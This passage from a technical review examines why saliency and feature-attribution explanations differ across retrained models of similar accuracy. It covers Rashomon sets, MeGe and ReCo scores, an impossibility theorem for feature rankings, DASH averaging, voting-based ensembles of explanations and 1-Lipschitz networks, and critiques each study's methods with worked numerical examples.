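The size of the Rashomon set did not reliably indicate how much its models disagreed. On the tabular datasets, varying the initial weights often produced the smallest sets but also the least overlap and the most contradictory predictions. On the image datasets, the overlap hardly changed as the tolerance rose from 0.1 to 3 points. Requiring the networks in cross-training to be even closer in accuracy would therefore probably not make their explanations more alike.

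Apicella and colleagues suggest several reasons why the sources differ less on images. One is that accidental agreement is more likely among the roughly 307 values in the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 map than among a handful of features. But the overlap expected by chance depends only on the share of features selected, so it is about 10% in either case. Another is the type of network, though they acknowledge that they cannot separate its effect from that of the type of data, since they never used both kinds of network on one dataset.

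One could measure how much the initial weights affect MeGe by training one group of networks on different folds from the same initial weights, and another on the same fold from different initial weights. Comparing the distances within each group would show how much of the disagreement comes from the data and how much from the initial weights.

### Other studies of retraining

In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) measured how much models' explanations agree by training a simple classifier to guess which of two networks an explanation came from. If the classifier's accuracy is M, the separability of the two networks is 2|M − 0.5|, and agreement is 1 minus the average separability across pairs. For four small networks that recognised handwritten digits and differed only in their random seed, the classifier was right about 97.6% of the time, an agreement of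 only 0.05.

Over all their experiments, which included networks that detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, agreement averaged about 33% for deep networks and 94% for support vector machines. This difference fits the theory, because training a support vector machine has essentially one best solution, so the seed has little effect. Bousquet and Elisseeff also proved that such machines are stable when the training data change slightly. Watson and colleagues found the problem in ensembles too, which combine the predictions of several networks.

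These percentages are not comparable with MeGe or top-feature overlap, because the classifier can use any systematic difference between two networks' maps. If one network's score for a corner pixel were always slightly higher than the other's, the classifier could be right every time, even if the maps were otherwise identical. It could also fail to separate two networks whose maps differ on every image but in no regular way.

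Apicella and colleagues mention three further studies. Müller and colleagues (2023) compared the effects of the initial weights, the model, the attribution method and the method's settings. Poiret and colleagues (2023) found that explanations within a Rashomon set tend to become more stable as the training set grows. Bogaert and colleagues found that language models with similar accuracy can give substantially different explanations for the same text.

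### Whether the disagreement is real

Retraining a network can change its attribution maps even when its behaviour hardly changes. Even a deterministic attribution method can exaggerate tiny differences between models. Gradients, for example, can differ greatly between two models whose outputs differ only by small, rapid ripples. Rerunning the method on one model cannot reveal this exaggeration.

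Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, devised a test of whether different explanations reflect a real difference between two models. Suppose both models predict house prices, and the top feature is income for model 1 and location for model 2. The pair passes only if a small change in income moves model 1's prediction more than model 2's, and a small change in location moves model 2's prediction more than model 1's.

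The researchers trained 85 models on each of two datasets, one on California house prices and one on wine quality. They kept the models whose squared error was within 15% of the best model's, which left 16 for house prices and 27 for wine quality, all combinations of decision trees. They then compared these models on 50 inputs per dataset.

| Dataset and method | Pairs with different top features | Share of those pairs that failed |
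|---|---|---|
| House prices, SHAP | 10% | 76% |
| House prices, LIME | 3% | 72% |
| Wine quality, SHAP | 12% | 66% |
| Wine quality, LIME | Under 1% | Too few to test |

If the explanations were unrelated to the models' sensitivities, each condition would hold about half the time and both would hold about a quarter of the time, so about 75% of the pairs would fail. The observed rates are close to this. Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between explanations in a Rashomon set often come from the attribution method rather than from the models.

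There are two reasons to doubt that the conclusion is this general. One is that SHAP and sensitivity measure different things. A model based on decision trees might add a large amount to the predicted price whenever income exceeds some threshold. For a district far above the threshold, income has a large SHAP score, but a small change in income has no effect. Within single models, the rank correlation between SHAP scores and sensitivities averaged only 0.63 for house prices and 0.29 for wine. A pair can therefore fail even though the two models really differ.

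The other reason is that the test selects for pairs of models whose top two features have nearly equal scores. Two models with scores of (0.50, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.50) have different top features, although the models may be almost the same. Such pairs would fail about as often as chance predicts, but a pair with scores of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) might pass. Reporting the failure rate separately for small and large gaps between the scores would show whether this explanation is right.

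LIME gave all 27 wine models the same top feature on almost every input, but Spieker and colleagues warn that it may be hiding real differences between the models.

The test would be easy to adapt to photographs. For each of two networks, one could paint over the region with the highest scores in its map and check whether its logit drops more than the other network's. This would require only the networks and maps that cross-training already provides. In the example with two ears, the models with maps (4, 0) and (0, 4) would pass, since removing the first ear lowers the first model's logit by 4 and leaves the second's unchanged.

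### An impossibility theorem

When the differences are real, no single ranking of the features can fit all the models. Caraker and colleagues state this as a theorem about three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful if it places feature j above feature k whenever a model gives j the higher importance.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model in the set.
- It is complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

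The theorem is that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two good models rank some pair of features in opposite orders. Suppose feature j is more important than feature k in model f, but k is more important than j in model g. A complete ranking must place one of them higher. If it places j higher, it must also do so for g because it is stable, but a ranking that is faithful to g must place k higher, which is a contradiction. If it places k higher, the same contradiction arises with f. Caraker and colleagues also verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematics.

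Correlation is needed only to show that such a pair of models exists, not in the proof itself. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a model does not change its average loss. The swapped model ranks the two features in the opposite order, unless they were tied.

Caraker and colleagues measured how common the problem is by training 20 models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. The models were gradient-boosted trees, which add many small decision trees one after another. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features changed order in three or more of the 20 models.

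A dataset counts as unstable if it has even one unstable pair of correlated features, and those two features may hardly matter, so the share of unstable datasets may overstate the problem. That share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the others. Part of this rise is expected because datasets with more features tend to have more correlated pairs. If each correlated pair had an independent 5% chance of being unstable, a dataset with 10 such pairs would count as unstable 40% of the time, and one with 100 pairs over 99% of the time.

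Correlation alone is not enough to make two features change order either. In the tumour data, the largest perimeter and the largest area have a correlation of 0.98 and changed order in 48% of comparisons. The mean area and the mean number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but changed order in only 2%, because one is clearly more important.

### From global rankings to attribution maps

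The theorem and the survey concern global rankings, which order features by their average importance over a dataset, whereas an attribution map covers one image. Caraker and colleagues argue that rankings for single inputs are at least as unstable on average, because averaging over inputs reduces variation between models. But averaging can also shrink the gap between two features. Suppose the scores for eyes and ears are 3 and 1 in half of the photographs, and 1 and 3 in the other half. If retraining changes each score by at most 0.1, the ranking stays the same in every photograph. Yet both features average about 2, so random differences between training runs determine their global order.

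Explanations of single cases can be unstable too. In a simulation of loan decisions with five correlated kinds of income, Caraker and colleagues found that 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants would receive a different main reason for rejection depending on which of 25 models the lender used.

The proof works for one image if one replaces importance with the pixel scores for that image. It is plausible that correlated pixels lead good image networks to opposite rankings, but nobody has proved this in general. The swapping argument works for fully connected networks, in which any two inputs can exchange roles. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so swapping two pixels usually produces a function that no network of that architecture computes. Image features such as eyes and ears are not interchangeable either.

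Mirror images are an exception. If every photograph is as likely as its mirror image, flipping all of a network's filters left to right gives a second network with the same average loss (apart from how the network treats the image's borders). For a perfectly symmetric photograph of a panda, the second network's map is the mirror image of the first's. If the first network relies mostly on the left ear, the second relies on the right ear to the same degree, so no complete ranking is faithful to both.

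### What a low MeGe score can mean

The theorem implies that fidelity and representativeness can conflict. If good models rely on different evidence, faithful maps of those models must differ, and a low MeGe score is correct. An attribution method that scored higher on the same networks might do so only because its maps fail to show the difference.

However, the MeGe score can be low even when each network's strategy works for many images. Suppose three of the five networks recognise pandas by their eyes and two by their ears, and both strategies work for thousands of photographs. If the maps are 0.1 apart for networks with the same strategy and 0.9 apart for networks with different strategies, the average distance is 0.58. By the printed formula, MeGe is 0.63, not much better than the 0.5 for unrelated maps. The score is low because the explanation depends on which network one happens to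 train, not because the explanation fails to generalise.

The individual distances contain more information than their average. In this example they form two groups, one near 0.1 and one near 0.9, whereas noise in the attribution method would tend to spread them around a single value. A histogram of S= could therefore help distinguish redundant evidence from noise.

### Averaging explanations over models

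Fixing every random seed is the simplest way to stop an explanation from changing. The explanation is then reproducible but just as arbitrary, since another seed would have given a different one. Apicella and colleagues recommend recording the seeds for the weights, data order and dropout separately, and training several models to see how much their explanations differ.

Caraker and colleagues instead propose DASH, a procedure that trains M models with different seeds and averages their feature importances. In the example with two ears, the average of (4, 0) and (0, 4) is (2, 2). Interchangeable features end up tied on average, so DASH gives up completeness for stability.

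The number of models DASH needs to rank two features depends on how close their average importances are. If Δ is the true gap between those averages and σ is the standard deviation of the gap from one model to another, DASH needs about 2.71 × σ²/Δ² models for a 5% chance of the wrong order. For the perimeter and area of the tumours, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so DASH would need about 120 models.

The measured flip rate for this pair was 45% with one model, 45% with ten, 30% with 25 and zero with 50. The zero is probably an artefact. Caraker and colleagues trained only 50 models for this test, so every ensemble of 50 without repeats contains the same models and gives the same result. Their formula predicts a flip rate of about 14% for ensembles of that size.

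Averaging also raises the agreement between maps, whatever causes them to disagree. If two single maps have a correlation of r, and their differences are independent from model to model, then two averages of M maps each have a correlation of Mr / (1 + (M − 1)r).

| Correlation between single maps | Averages of 5 models | Averages of 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
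| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

Maps that are each averaged over 25 models can therefore agree well even if maps from single models hardly agree. A high MeGe for averaged maps would not show that any individual network had a general strategy.

An average also explains a group of models rather than the one in use. Watson and colleagues mention pneumonia detectors that relied on a metal token in the X-ray that revealed the hospital. If one network in 25 had this flaw, its map would contribute only 4% to the average, and the token might not stand out. Checking a particular network therefore requires its own map. Apicella and colleagues advise showing the variation next to any average, for example by reporting how often each feature is among the individual models' top features.

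### When ensembles of explanations help

In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues studied when a combined explanation is better than the best single one. They divided each image into square patches, ranked the patches by attribution score, and combined the rankings with voting rules. In a Borda count, for instance, a patch earns more points the higher it is in each ranking, and its total points determine its place in the combined ranking.

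These rules come with theoretical guarantees if the rankings are independent, noisy copies of one true ranking π*, and the probability of a ranking π falls exponentially with its distance from π*:

P(π | π*) ∝ exp(−γ d(π, π*)),

where a larger γ means less noise. Independence mattered little in practice. Combining explanations of models trained on separate parts of a dataset gave no meaningful improvement over combining those of models trained on the same data.

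The noise assumption mattered more. In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues combined the explanations of ten attribution methods for a single network, once using all ten methods and once using only the best few. For the smaller set, they chose the smallest number of methods for which the distances passed a statistical test of the exponential form. The table shows how well a ResNet-18 classified images after Xu and colleagues masked the 20 highest-ranked patches, so lower is better.

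| Combination | ImageNet, all methods | ImageNet, selected | Skin images, all methods | Skin images, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | – | 0.52 | – |
| Simple average | 0.37 | – | 0.57 | – |
| Borda count | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Schulze method | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Kemeny–Young method | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

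On ImageNet, every combination of all ten methods did worse than the best single method, while every selected combination did better. But on a related measure, which counts changed predictions, no selected combination beat the best single method on ImageNet.

It is also unclear whether the noise model explains the gain. The selection starts with the best methods and removes weak ones, which could improve the result on its own. The published results do not include a simple average of the same selected methods, which would have been an informative control.

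The assumption of one true ranking fails when models have different strategies. Suppose one network ranks five parts of a photograph as eyes, nose, bamboo, sky, ears, and another ranks them as ears, nose, bamboo, sky, eyes. A Borda count with 4 points for first place and 0 for last gives 6 points to the nose and 4 each to the eyes, ears and bamboo. The combined explanation puts the nose first, although neither network does, and ties the bamboo with the eyes and ears, each of which is one network's main evidence. Grouping the maps by similarity before combining them would avoid this.

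### 1-Lipschitz networks

Averaging changes only the explanation, but Fel and colleagues changed the models themselves. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks, which limit how fast the output can change with the input, on CIFAR-10 and compared them with ResNet-18 networks of similar accuracy, about 78%. MeGe and ReCo were both higher for the 1-Lipschitz networks with every attribution method except Grad-CAM++.

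| Method | ReCo, ResNet-18 | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 | +0.75 |
| Saliency | 0.15 | 0.81 | +0.66 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.60 | +0.49 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.09 | 0.50 | +0.41 |
| RISE | 0.52 | 0.84 | +0.32 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.03 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 | −0.25 |

The four methods that produce grainy maps improved most, which suggests that these networks have less noisy gradients. But RISE, which doesn't use gradients, also improved by 0.32, so the networks' outputs must differ in some relevant way too.

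The two-ear example suggests how the constraint could help. It limits the length of the gradient, √(w₁² + w₂²), to 1. For a photograph with both ears, a model with weights (1, 0) then has a logit of 1, while one with weights (0.71, 0.71) has a logit of 1.41. If training rewards a large logit for the correct class, it will push the weights towards an even split, and separately trained models will have similar maps. Ridge regression also pushes the weights towards an even split, because its penalty on (2, 2) is half of its penalty on (4, 0). Fel and colleagues did not test whether 1-Lipschitz networks spread their reliance over redundant evidence in this way.

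The experiment does not show that the constraint caused the improvement, because the two groups of networks also had different architectures. The 1-Lipschitz networks were far shallower than a ResNet-18, with three convolutional layers, each followed by average pooling, and one output layer. A shallow network may have smoother gradients and fewer possible strategies even without the constraint.

The size of the network may also have changed which pairs ReCo compares. By the earlier estimate, the network that had not trained on the image was the one in error in almost all of the ResNets' contradictory pairs. A small, constrained network may memorise less. If it were right on 80% of its training images and 78% of new ones, and errors were independent, the network that had not trained on the image would be the one in error in only 53% of contradictory pairs. The two ReCo scores would then be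 based on different kinds of contradiction.

Training the small network without the constraint and a ResNet-18 with it would separate the effect of the constraint from the effect of the architecture. Reporting training accuracy for all four combinations would show whether the contradictory pairs are comparable.
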